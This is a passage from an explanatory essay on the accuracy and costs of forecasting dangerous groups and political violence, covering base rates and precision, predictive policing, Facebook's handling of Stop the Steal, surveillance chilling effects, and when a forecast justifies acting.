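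| 90% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 75% | 15 | about 120 | 11% |
| 50% | 10 | about 17 | 37% |
| 25% | 5 | about 2 | 76% |

Even with an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, the platform would have to miss half of the dangerous groups to reach a precision of 37%. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that the precision of random guessing equals the base rate, so readers need the base rate to interpret a precision-recall curve. Random guessing on the platform would have a precision of 0.2%. The platform's 3.5% precision is about 17 times that, though still low.

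McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure for choosing between models when events are rare. They show that this measure can favour models that improve mainly for subgroups in which the event is more common. A police force that chose its software this way might get a model that had improved only for the district where the predicted event is most common. That is a good reason not to select models on this measure alone, but anyone who acts on the flags still needs to know their precision.

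Medical researchers face the same problem and have tested it more carefully. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancer in images of the oesophagus, scored as if there were 100 normal images for each cancerous one. One team's model had an average AUC of about 0.95 on the public training images, but 0.77 on a separate set. When the model caught 90% of the cancerous images in that set, only 1.1% of the images it flagged were cancerous, hardly better than picking images at random.

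A test can also contain too few events to show how well a model works. The draft paper *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) tested a model of conflict onset on the last six months of 2023. Its AUC was a perfect 1 because the period had only one onset, in Mali, and the model ranked it first. Across many successive test periods containing 67 onsets, the model's AUC three months ahead was 0.68 and the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.03.

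### Choosing what to predict

The base rate depends on whether the platform is trying to predict any protest, a violent protest or a lasting violent movement, because these differ enormously in frequency. The next table changes only the target, keeping recall at 90% and the false-alarm rate at 5%. The frequencies are again invented.

| Target | Cases in 10,000 groups | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
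|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any protest | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| A violent protest | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Serious offline harm | 20 | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| A lasting violent movement | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

A supplier could therefore report a precision of 67% for protests to a customer worried about violent movements. The real gap would probably be wider than in the table, because a model has fewer past cases of a rare target to learn from.

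Something similar happens when researchers count continuing crises as well as new ones. Soltani and colleagues collected the US State Department's severe travel warnings for 60 countries. A warning was in force in 30% of country-months, but a new one began in only 1.4%. Most months with a warning would be easy to predict because the country already had one the month before.

Widening the time window also makes the target more common. PDRI-DevLab's *Forecasting DOS Travel Advisories with Machine Learning for Peace Data* (2024), a report from the same research group at the University of Pennsylvania, compares forecasts of new warnings in a given month with forecasts over a three-month window. With the wider window, the AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.90 and the area under the precision-recall curve rises from 0.31 to 0.57. But the precision-recall score for random guessing also doubles, from 0.01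 to 0.02, so both forecasts beat guessing by about the same factor. The wider window gives fewer false alarms, but its warnings are less specific.

*A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026), a preprint, covers 265 countries and territories and counts 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years, a base rate of 11.4%. Its best model has an AUC of 0.95. The abstract describes this as the highest "accuracy" but doesn't give the model's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are correct.

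If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.95 means a false-alarm rate of about 15% at 90% recall. Precision would then be about 44% for instability as the preprint defines it, which could be useful, but only about 1.2% for the platform's 20 dangerous groups in 10,000. Some of the preprint's main predictors, such as population size and income per person, change slowly, so the model may be better at distinguishing unstable countries from stable ones than at predicting when trouble will start.

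The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, forecasts a much rarer event, a new mass killing within a country. It defines this as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. According to its report *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), this happens in about 1.4% of countries a year, or roughly two countries. The project ranks 168 countries by risk, and about two in three new mass killings occur in countries that were in its top 30.

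Thirty countries chosen at random would include only 18% of new mass killings, so the ranking is clearly informative. But only one or two of the 30 listed countries will have a new mass killing in a typical year, so treating each listing as an alarm would give a precision of about 5%. The project instead publishes a probability for each country and calls the ranking a starting point for further analysis. Only four countries had a probability above 10% for 2024–25. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reported that India ranked highest in the 2025–26 assessment among countries without large-scale violence already under way. India's estimated risk by the end of 2026 was 7.5%, so a new mass killing there was unlikely even by the model's estimate.

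The Early Warning Project assesses the risk of mass killing rather than genocide, which is rarer still. Its *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains that there have been too few genocides for a model to learn useful patterns from them. Ulfelder had recommended the same approach, and also suggested forecasting smaller atrocities that might be the start of something larger. A broader target gives the model more to learn from and makes more of its warnings correct, but some of those warnings will be about events less serious than the one people most want to prevent.

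### Crime predictions in Plainfield

*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes how journalists at The Markup carried out one of the few outside checks of a commercial prediction system used by police. The software, from Geolitica (formerly PredPol), told police in Plainfield, New Jersey, where and when to expect certain crimes.

The Markup's journalists found 23,760 predictions for 25 February to 18 December 2018 on an unsecured server. Each specified a type of crime, a square about 500 feet wide and a police shift of just under 12 hours. The journalists removed the 129 predictions whose squares police had visited during the shift, since a patrol might have deterred the crime, and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports. They enlarged the squares to 600 feet to favor the predictions, and counted a prediction as correct if police received a report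 of the predicted type of crime in the enlarged square during the shift.

Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than 0.5%, were correct. For robbery and aggravated assault, 32 of 5,722 predictions were correct (0.6%), and for burglary, about 0.1% were. The software also predicted only 34 of the 336 crimes it was meant to, a recall of 10%.

Most of these predictions were bound to be wrong. According to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), the software made about 80 predictions a day, but the town never had more than 22 reported crimes of any kind in a day, and it averaged only about one a day of the types the software predicted. Even if each of the 336 crimes had matched a different prediction, fewer than 1.5% of predictions would have been correct. The low precision therefore doesn't prove that the software had no skill, though the low recall gives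 little reason to think it had much. The Markup judged it slightly better than picking locations at random.

When the journalists counted any reported crime as a success, 18% of predictions were correct. The software was no better, but more predictions came true because this broader target was more common.

Many crimes never reach the police, so some predictions may have been right without anyone knowing. A government survey found that 41% of victims of violent crime had reported it. If that held for robberies and assaults in Plainfield, and unreported ones matched predictions as often as reported ones, the success rate would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%. A more serious limitation is that Plainfield is only one small town. Geolitica didn't respond to the findings, but when police in Elgin, Illinois, complained about its predictions, the company warned that the software might not work well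 in places with little crime, which is what Bayes' rule implies.

### When the base rate changes

A flag from the same software can mean quite different things in two places. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates the risk that defendants will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. Its developers built it from cases in about 300 jurisdictions. In those data, 7% of the people with the highest score for violence were arrested for a violent crime while on release.

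The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compares how often released defendants faced new violent charges after the tool rated them as high risk for violence. The rate was about 1% in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, 3% in Kentucky and 14% in New Jersey. In Cook County, the rate for defendants without the flag was 0.5%, only about half a percentage point lower than for those with it.

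Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) write in *Against Predictive Optimization* that the base rate of violence in some jurisdictions is less than a tenth of that in the tool's training data. They argue that this leads courts to detain too many people, because the tool's thresholds assume a much higher risk. The Appeal's figures don't measure base rates directly, because they cover only people who had a high score and were released by a judge. New Jersey released 96% of defendants and Kentucky released 69%, so some of the variation may come from the judges rather than the defendants. Even so, a judge in Cook County would have been badly wrong to assume that a high score meant a 7% risk.

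Base rates also change over time. Suppose a wave of riots raises the number of dangerous groups on the platform from 20 to 200 a month, while recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Precision rises from 3.5% to about 27%. If the platform measures precision during the riots and still relies on that figure afterward, it will greatly overestimate the share of flagged groups that are dangerous. Logan Koepke, a policy analyst quoted by The Appeal, uses the term "zombie predictions" for estimates based on data from before a reform that lowered the risk.

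If only the base rate has changed, the platform can correct for it by multiplying the likelihood ratio, which is still 18, by the new prior odds. But organisers may also start using different words or a different app, and then the old recall and false-alarm rate no longer apply either.

### Reviewing the flags

A flag with low precision can still be useful if responding to it takes little effort. The 517 flagged groups are about 5% of the total but contain 90% of the dangerous ones. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, that takes about 86 hours a month, compared with almost 1,700 hours to review all 10,000. Ulfelder similarly argued that even an imprecise warning of mass killing is valuable if waiting would do great harm, or if prevention takes fairly few resources and sometimes works.

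This argument depends on the response to a flag staying minor. A few minutes spent reading public posts may be reasonable at a precision of 3.5%, but removing 499 harmless groups would be much harder to defend. The argument also depends on reviewers staying attentive when about 28 of every 29 flags are false. Jaspers and colleagues describe the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching images are more likely to overlook something because it is rare. Similarly, a reviewer who has dismissed 50 harmless groups in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly. PDRI-DevLab warns that policymakers may stop trusting a model altogether if it often raises false alarms.

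A good review can greatly raise precision. Suppose the reviewer, like the classifier, recognises 90% of dangerous groups and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. About 16 of the 18 dangerous groups and 25 of the 499 harmless ones would remain after the review, raising precision from 3.5% to 39%. Each such check multiplies the odds that a flagged group is dangerous by 18, so a third would raise precision to 92%. However, each check also misses some dangerous groups, and recall would fall to 73% after the third.

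The reviewer's mistakes, however, are unlikely to be independent of the classifier's. A group that jokes about burning down the town hall may mislead both for the same reason. The reviewer reads the same posts, may have learned from the same past cases, and knows that the classifier has already flagged the group. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of the harmless groups that the classifier flagged, rather than 5%, about 200 of them remain and precision is only 7.5%. The reviewer's false-alarm rate for all groups is irrelevant here, because the only harmless groups the reviewer sees are those that look most dangerous.

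Using several AI models as reviewers doesn't remove this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied language models that judge the work of other AI systems. Across ten such judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21. At that correlation, ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) is about 3.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge tended to make the same mistakes, so passing cases from one to the other achieved little.

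Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a much higher correlation for forecasts. He asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 comes from how he measured error, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The models also date from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may differ more. Even so, a platform that asked three models about each group shouldn't treat their agreement as three separate pieces of evidence.

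A second check is more useful if it draws on different information from the first. Someone who knows the town might recognise the group's threats as a running joke between football fans, and a call to the organisers might show that the "attack" is a water fight. The platform could also wait a day to see what the group does next, although by then it may have fewer ways to respond.

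## What have false alarms and misses cost?

In November 2020, Facebook had to decide within days whether a fast-growing political movement was dangerous. An internal task force later concluded that the company had failed, and described the miss in unusual detail in a report that BuzzFeed News published in full in April 2021.

### Stop the Steal

The first Facebook group called Stop the Steal appeared on election night, 3 November, and spread the false claim that Donald Trump was being robbed of victory. Staff flagged it because its comments contained a lot of hate and incitement to violence, and Facebook disabled it on 5 November. By then it had more than 360,000 members, and tens of thousands were joining every hour, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*.

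That flag was correct, but Facebook missed most of what followed. New groups with the same slogan sprang up at once, and staff found the early signals unclear on whether someone was coordinating them and whether there was enough harm to act against the slogan itself. The task force wrote that it had been very difficult to tell an organised attempt to discredit the election from protected speech by people who were afraid and confused.

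Facebook's rules made the problem worse because staff applied them to one post, page or group at a time. Most posts broke no rule on their own, even when hate and incitement surrounded them, and staff could remove a group only once it had enough violations. Reports of misinformation also far exceeded what reviewers and fact-checkers could handle. The company recognised the groups as a single movement only after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* counted 66 Stop the Steal groups still active two days after the riot. The largest had 14,000 members and described its aim as making people aware of fraudulent voting, which is lawful even if the fraud did not happen.

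Looking back, the task force found clear signs of organisation. About 67% of people in Stop the Steal groups had joined through an invitation, and 0.3% of inviters sent 30% of the invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited roughly 500 or more others, and 88 of them also ran other Stop the Steal groups. But 82% of inviters invited fewer than ten people. Facebook had capped invitations at 100 per person per day and added a stricter hourly limit for some new groups, but the groups still grew substantially.

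The task force admitted that a democratic movement or a human-rights campaign may grow by the same methods, so it treated rapid growth as a sign of danger only when combined with hate or incitement. Nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups had at least five items that Facebook classed as violence and incitement, compared with 0.89% of all "civic" groups (Facebook's term for groups about politics and social issues).

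This gives a likelihood ratio of about 48, far better than the imaginary platform's classifier, which has a ratio of 18. But if only one civic group in 1,000 had belonged to the movement, about 95% of the groups with this warning sign would not have been part of it. The test would also have missed more than half of the Stop the Steal groups.

The content was much less useful for identifying dangerous individuals. People in the network that spread the movement's claims posted only 31% more incitement than the wider community, too small a difference to show who was dangerous. The task force considered each person's speech protected and attributed the harm to the movement as a whole. Acting against the whole movement would therefore have restricted many people who had done nothing wrong, even if the forecast was right.

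Facebook also had blunter tools, temporary limits it called "break the glass" measures. It turned on a set of them before the election, then turned some off after election night passed without serious trouble. One of the measures reduced the visibility of posts that an algorithm predicted might break the rules on violence and hate. Former employees told NPR that the company had removed these safeguards too soon.

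A Facebook data scientist estimated in 2019 that slowing posts that had passed through a long chain of shares would reduce political misinformation by 25% in links and by half in photos. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said Facebook used this measure sparingly because it reduced the spread of all content equally, including "completely benign speech", but he gave no figure for how much benign speech it affected.

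The January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol showed how serious a miss can be. Gizmodo Australia reported that at least five people died during and after it, from causes including a police shooting and medical emergencies. The US Justice Department later reported about 140 assaults on police officers and more than $2.8 million in losses. The attack also interrupted Congress's certification of the election result.

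Far more people had died during an earlier failure by Facebook. In 2017 Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. A 2018 human-rights report commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had failed to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

It is uncertain how much Facebook could have limited the harm at the Capitol. Stone said the attackers and those who encouraged them were responsible. The movement's leaders also promoted it at rallies and in the media, and they turned the removal of the first group into a grievance on a bus tour across the country. Wider removals in November might have reduced the crowd in January, or might have moved the organising to other apps and given the leaders another grievance.

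### The Patriot Party

The task force claimed more success with the Patriot Party, an attempt to found a new party by Trump supporters who thought Stop the Steal had achieved too little. Its groups had levels of hate and incitement similar to Stop the Steal's, but this time staff already knew the network. When Facebook closed a group and many of its members moved to another, staff limited what the new group could do. They also restricted the people who had sent the most invitations. The task force concluded that Facebook had stopped the Patriot Party before it could spread.

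Some of its figures fit this claim. Only 1.1% of members of the Stop the Steal groups that Facebook had acted against joined a Patriot Party group that it later acted against. But the party might have stayed small anyway, because the task force noted that prominent figures were reluctant to break with the Republicans. It also noted that closing Stop the Steal groups may have helped the new party grow.

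The party had already spread to some extent. One private Patriot Party group had about 23,500 members, and on 31 December someone posted an image there calling on people to occupy Congress on 6 January. That is good evidence of danger in at least one group. But founding a party is one of the most basic political freedoms, and if Facebook did stop this one, it also stopped supporters who had no violent plans.

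### Two decisions that Facebook regretted or reversed

Three weeks before the same election, Facebook sent a *New York Post* story to fact-checkers and reduced its distribution while waiting for their reply. The story made corruption allegations about Joe Biden's family, based on files from a laptop that had belonged to his son Hunter. The FBI had warned Facebook about a possible Russian disinformation operation concerning the Biden family and Burisma, a Ukrainian energy company with ties to Hunter Biden.

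Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to Congress in August 2024 that the story had not been Russian disinformation and that "in retrospect, we shouldn't have demoted the story", as The Hill's *Zuckerberg says Biden officials ‘pressured’ Meta to ‘censor’ content* reported. Meta no longer demotes items in the United States while it waits for fact-checkers, according to a passage of the letter quoted in The Daily Beast's *Mark Zuckerberg Rolls Over for MAGA in Groveling Letter*.

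The forecast in this case came from the FBI rather than from an AI system. When Facebook acted, it had a warning that matched the subject of the story but no finding that the story was false. A temporary limit was a defensible response to that evidence, and many people would have praised it if the files had been forged. But even a few days' delay matters three weeks before an election. Nobody knows how many people missed the story or whether it would have changed any votes. The decision also damaged trust. Fortune (2024) reported that Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee were still citing it as evidence of censorship almost four years later.

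The other decision concerned the origin of COVID-19. On 8 February 2021, Facebook announced that it would remove claims that the virus was man-made. The announcement appeared in Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a blog post that the company updated throughout the pandemic. Facebook had consulted health organisations, including the World Health Organization, and described the claim as debunked. It would also remove claims that vaccines are toxic or that catching the disease is safer than vaccination, and it warned that it might remove groups, pages and accounts that repeatedly shared any of these claims.

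Facebook dropped the rule on man-made origins on 26 May, after 107 days, "in light of ongoing investigations". Fortune (2021) reported that President Biden had just ordered American intelligence agencies to investigate the question. Facebook had mistakenly treated an open question as settled, though the reversal didn't mean that the claim was true.

The claim also had a weaker connection to physical harm than others on the list. Someone who believes that vaccines are toxic may refuse one and die, so removing such posts may have saved lives. A belief about the origin of the virus carries no comparable medical risk, although it may encourage hostility towards Chinese people. Facebook could have labelled posts about the origin instead of removing them, as it did with about 50 million other items about COVID-19 in April 2020. It didn't announce how many posts it had removed under the rule or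 whether it restored them.

Zuckerberg's letter also complained that the Biden administration had pressed Facebook for months in 2021 to remove COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. But he wrote that "we own our decisions" (Business Insider) and that the company had made some choices it wouldn't make today (The Washington Times, 2024). He was writing to a Republican committee chairman ten weeks before an election, which may have influenced the mistakes he admitted. Meta went further in January 2025, when it announced that it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post.

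### Police monitoring in Philadelphia

Police can do harm with a forecast even if they don't remove a post or ban a march. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, June 2026) disclosed a confidential December 2025 bulletin about opposition to AI data centres. It came from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center (an office that shares intelligence between police agencies) inside the Philadelphia Police Department. The center sent the bulletin to agencies across the country, warning that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres in its region.

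The analysts had "medium confidence" in the threat but no specific information about a plan to attack a site near Philadelphia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026). Some of the posts they cited were alarming, including talk of burning down data centres or visiting them with explosives, but others were a Facebook meme and a reference to the revolt against thinking machines in the science-fiction novel *Dune*. The bulletin also treated "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest that the US constitution protects, as an indicator of extremist risk.

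Police would be careless to ignore a post about explosives, because an attack could kill guards, technicians or firefighters. But such a post is mainly evidence about its author, and the bulletin used it to support a warning about a much wider group. The warning also gave no date or probability, so nobody can fairly count it as a correct flag or a false alarm. A police spokesman, Sgt. Eric Gripp, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such assessments provide "situational awareness" and don't treat lawful speech as criminal. He declined to say whether the monitoring had continued.

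Neither news report indicates that AI found the posts, but other agencies have used AI for similar work. In March 2021 the US Postal Service used AI tools to follow right-leaning accounts discussing protests against lockdowns and 5G, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026), which argues for restricting such monitoring. So people on the left and the right both have reason to worry about false alarms.

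An official label may do more damage once other agencies rely on it. Between December 2022 and May 2023, authorities in Georgia obtained at least 17 arrest warrants connected to protests against a police training centre near Atlanta. In sworn statements supporting the warrants, they claimed that the US Department of Homeland Security had classified the protest group Defend the Atlanta Forest as domestic violent extremists.

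DHS had never made this classification, according to a letter from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023), a civil-rights organisation that objected to the department's use of the term. The people named in the warrants included a legal observer and three people who ran a bail fund. The classification was false, although the police had reason to fear violence because some opponents of the centre had burned construction equipment.

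### Does surveillance make people speak or assemble less?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities because they fear the consequences. It is hard to measure because researchers have to estimate what people would otherwise have said or done.

Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013 revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jon Penney counted the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, so that a gap between the two lines would show a sudden change in views.

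Views of the articles dropped immediately by more than 30%. Two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, and when Penney excluded it, the drop was just under 25%. He compared the articles with others less likely to raise privacy concerns, but he had no true control group because the leaks could have affected everyone.

*The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Signpost, points out that Penney's study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That gradual move is unlikely to explain a sudden drop of a quarter, but it could explain the decline over the following months, which Penney took as a sign of a lasting chilling effect and which appeared only when he excluded the Hamas data. An earlier study of Google searches found a drop of only about 5%.

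Elizabeth Stoycheff tested speech more directly in an experiment also published in 2016. She showed 255 Americans an invented Facebook post about air strikes against the Islamic State and asked how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own post. About half had first read a reminder that the NSA monitors what citizens do online.

The reminder had no significant effect on the participants as a whole. But Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that the majority, who supported or tolerated surveillance, became less willing to speak when they thought most Americans disagreed with them. This suggests that surveillance may especially silence minority opinions. However, the experiment was small and measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The result also depends on a combination of three factors, so it is more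 likely to be a fluke than a simple difference between two groups would be.

In 2026, Festic, Büchi and colleagues reported a stronger test in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. They contacted 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland 19 times over six weeks, and each time randomly chose whether to show them a description of how companies or governments collect data about people. Participants then rated how comfortable they felt searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online.

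Individual participants felt less comfortable after seeing such an account than they did at other times. But people who saw more of these accounts over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than people who saw fewer. The effect may therefore be brief, although the second comparison was a weak test because random assignment would have given most participants similar totals. Someone who feels uneasy may also still post, so less comfort does not necessarily mean less posting.

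Studies of actual behaviour are less consistent. A review by Festic and colleagues includes an analysis of more than seven million Facebook comments from before and after Germany introduced a law against online hate speech. The share of deleted comments rose slightly, but there was no other sign of self-censorship. A survey of 504 people in Hong Kong found that the 2020 national security law had no direct effect on political expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but this fear was associated with more political activity as well as more care about privacy. Some respondents may have hidden their views from the researchers, as Kuran's theory of preference falsification predicts.

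There is less evidence about assembly. Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) note that few researchers have studied how surveillance technology at protests affects activists and police. Chinese cities with more facial-recognition capacity have fewer protests. But police can use the technology to detain organisers before a protest grows, so fear of being watched may not be the main reason.

On this evidence, knowing about surveillance probably makes some people more cautious for a while, but nobody has reliably shown how many protests it prevents.

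### Who bears each error

A miss harms the people a violent movement attacks and sometimes the movement's own members, as when several members of the crowd died at the Capitol. It may also harm a whole country if the violence threatens an election or starts a war, and economists estimate that preventing wars saves far more than it costs. A false alarm mainly harms the members of the movement wrongly flagged, but also everyone who would have joined them or wanted to hear them.

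False alarms can affect far more people than misses, though usually less severely. Suppose each of the 499 harmless groups flagged on the imaginary platform has 400 members. If the platform limits all of them, almost 200,000 people will find it harder to organise, and most will never know why. The two dangerous groups it misses might injure or kill only a few people.

Misses are usually easier to see than false alarms, because a death or a fire leads to an investigation and investigators look for warnings that someone ignored. Some misses stay hidden, for instance when nobody connects an assault with the online group where the attackers met. False alarms tend to become public when the target is powerful. The *New York Post* had allies in Congress and eventually received an admission from Zuckerberg. If a false alarm causes a small tenants' group's posts to reach fewer people, the group may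 conclude that nobody is interested.

It can also be hard to challenge surveillance in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" did not give people the right to challenge an Army programme that monitored protesters against the Vietnam War. Later cases have narrowed that ruling, according to *First Amendment Limitations on Public Disclosure of Protest Surveillance*, an article in the Columbia Law Review. Police analysts have a reason to flag too much because misses are more visible than false alarms. An analyst who misses an attack may face an inquiry, but one who flags a harmless group may never hear about it again. Platforms face more pressure to avoid false alarms, at least when these affect prominent people.

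Nobody can reverse a death, and serious injuries may last a lifetime. Platforms and prosecutors can undo most false alarms, but not the delay they cause. A group that has 500 members a week before a march and doubles every day will have 64,000 on the day of the march. If a platform stops the group's growth for three days and then restores it, the group will have only 8,000. Few real groups double every day for a week, but when growth depends on earlier growth, a short delay can lose a movement most of its support. The smaller number may also discourage people who would march only as part of a large crowd.

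Delaying dangerous groups is attractive for the same reason, but it doesn't always work. Stop the Steal lost its main group after two days and kept growing, because it had famous supporters, rallies, media attention and dozens of replacement groups. A tenants' campaign with a single group and a council vote on Friday has none of these advantages. If a reviewer takes until Monday to decide the campaign is harmless, it will have lost its chance to influence the vote.

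## When is a forecast strong enough to justify acting?

If a platform flags a tenants' campaign the day before a council vote, it doesn't have time to find out whether the campaign is dangerous, but it can still estimate whether acting would do more good than harm on average.

Let p be the probability that the group will cause harm if nobody acts, and H the size of that harm. Let e be the share of the harm that the action would prevent, and F the cost of taking the action against a harmless group. With probability p the group is dangerous, and acting saves e × H. With probability 1 − p the group is harmless, and acting costs F. Acting is therefore better than doing nothing when

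p × e × H > (1 − p) × F

The two sides are equal when p is the break-even risk, F / (F + e × H). This risk is 10% if the prevented harm, e × H, is as bad as nine false alarms, and 1% if that harm is as bad as 99.

On the imaginary platform, 18 of the 517 flagged groups are dangerous, or one for every 28 harmless groups. To justify acting at that average risk, the harm prevented must be at least about 28 times the harm done by a false alarm. Few actions prevent all of the harm, though. If limiting a group prevents only a fifth of it, the harm from a dangerous group must be about 139 times the harm from a false alarm. Suppose 400 people lose a week of organising because of a false alarm. The platform would then have to consider the harm from one dangerous group at least 139 times as bad as that loss. Many people would accept that if the harm is several deaths, but few would if it is a row of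 broken windows.

The rule includes F only when the group is harmless, but acting against a dangerous group also burdens its peaceful members. Most members of Stop the Steal, for example, hurt nobody. That burden reduces the benefit of acting, which can even be negative if the action gives a movement a new grievance and makes violence more likely.

### Why the average risk is misleading

The flagged groups don't all have a risk of 3.5%. The next table divides them by risk score, again assuming that the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The last column shows how large the prevented harm must be, as a multiple of F, to justify acting.

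| Risk score | Dangerous groups | Harmless groups | Average risk | Prevented harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5 | about 2 | 76% | 0.3 × F |
| High | 5 | about 16 | 24% | 3 × F |
| Medium | 5 | about 104 | 4.6% | 21 × F |
| Just above the threshold | 3 | about 378 | 0.8% | 126 × F |

Suppose the platform values the prevented harm at 50 times F. Because 50 is more than 28, acting on all 517 flags brings a net gain of 401 F (18 × 50 − 499). But the 381 groups just above the threshold contribute a loss of 228 F, so leaving them alone raises the net gain to 629 F. A platform that judged by the average would limit these 381 groups, almost three-quarters of those flagged, mainly because other groups are dangerous.

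Relying on the average can also make a platform too cautious. If the prevented harm is worth only 10 times F, a platform that relies on the average would never act, even though acting on the roughly 27 groups with high and very high scores would still do more good than harm.

The platform should therefore lower its threshold only until the next group's own risk falls to the break-even point. That point also varies between groups, because H and F do. For example, a delay harms a campaign far more in the week of its vote.

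### The value of waiting

The platform can also wait for more evidence. Suppose 100 groups each have a 5% risk of causing harm H, wrongly acting on a group does harm F, and H is 100 times F. If acting today would prevent half of H, acting on all 100 groups brings an expected net gain of 155 F (5 × 50 − 95).

Suppose that by tomorrow the platform will have new, independent evidence that correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous groups and wrongly implicates 5% of the harmless ones. It would then act on about nine groups instead of 100. If acting tomorrow still prevents 40% of the harm, waiting gains about 175 F and is the better choice. If it prevents only 30%, waiting gains about 130 F and the platform should act today.

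If 100 groups each have a 75% risk of being dangerous, waiting would be a mistake even if the action worked just as well tomorrow. Most of these groups are dangerous, so waiting for new evidence would mean sparing few harmless groups and wrongly clearing seven or eight dangerous ones. Waiting is most valuable when the risk is low enough that new evidence could easily change the decision.

Viral stories leave little time to judge whether a forecast is strong enough to act on. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) simulated Twitter removing every post about a misleading story. Removal after 30 minutes cut the total number of posts by 94%, compared with only 56% after four hours.

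How long it is safe to wait also depends on what can still be done later. *If You Only Have a Hammer* (Rauh, Seimon and colleagues, 2024) models a government that can either prevent an armed conflict early or de-escalate it late. In the model, being able to de-escalate reduced the government's incentive to prevent. Similarly, a city with enough police in reserve to contain a riot has less reason to ban a march because of a weak forecast.

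### Milder actions and circuit breakers

A milder action usually has a lower F, but it often prevents less harm. Suppose a dangerous group would do 1,000 units of harm. Removing the group prevents 80% of this, but does 100 units of harm if the group is harmless. Showing its posts to fewer people prevents 40%, but does 10 units of harm if the group is harmless. The break-even risk is then 11% for removal and 2.4% for reduced distribution.

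Removing a group is the platform's best choice only when the risk is above about 18%, not whenever it exceeds 11%. At a risk of 15%, removal is better than doing nothing, but reduced distribution is better still. Comparing a severe action only with inaction makes it look justified at too low a risk.

A mild action can be harder to justify than a severe one if it prevents little harm. A label that nobody reads, for example, spares the group but protects no one. If reduced distribution prevented only 4% of the harm, its break-even risk would be 20%, higher than for removal.

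Circuit breakers slow a fast-growing story while people check it. They are meant to keep F low without losing too much of e. For example, the platform may stop recommending the story but still let users post about it. This gives people time to gather evidence and does less harm than removing the story.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied circuit breakers with a model adapted from research on infectious diseases. They used data from the 2020 US election, for which they and their partners had identified 430 misleading stories. In the model, a story becomes more visible when accounts with many followers post about it, and its visibility fades as people lose interest. They fitted the model to 454 bursts of activity, totaling about 10 million posts, then reran each burst with different measures in place.

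A circuit breaker that reduced a story's visibility by only 10%, starting after four hours, cut posts by 45%. The effect is so large because fewer early posts mean fewer people see the story and post about it later. This result assumes that the platform slows every misleading story, and the benefit was much smaller when it slowed only one in five.

The researchers considered a combination of modest measures more realistic:

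- A circuit breaker slows 5% of the misleading content by 10% after two hours.
- The platform removes a fifth of that slowed content after four hours.
- Prompts to think about accuracy reduce sharing by 10%.
- Accounts that Twitter had already removed stay banned.
- Verified accounts, and those with more than 100,000 followers, lose access after spreading three misleading stories.

Together these measures cut the number of posts by 53%. The circuit breaker can explain only a little of that drop, because it affects only one story in 20. The prompts alone cut posts by 26%, and they work without a forecast of which story will go viral.

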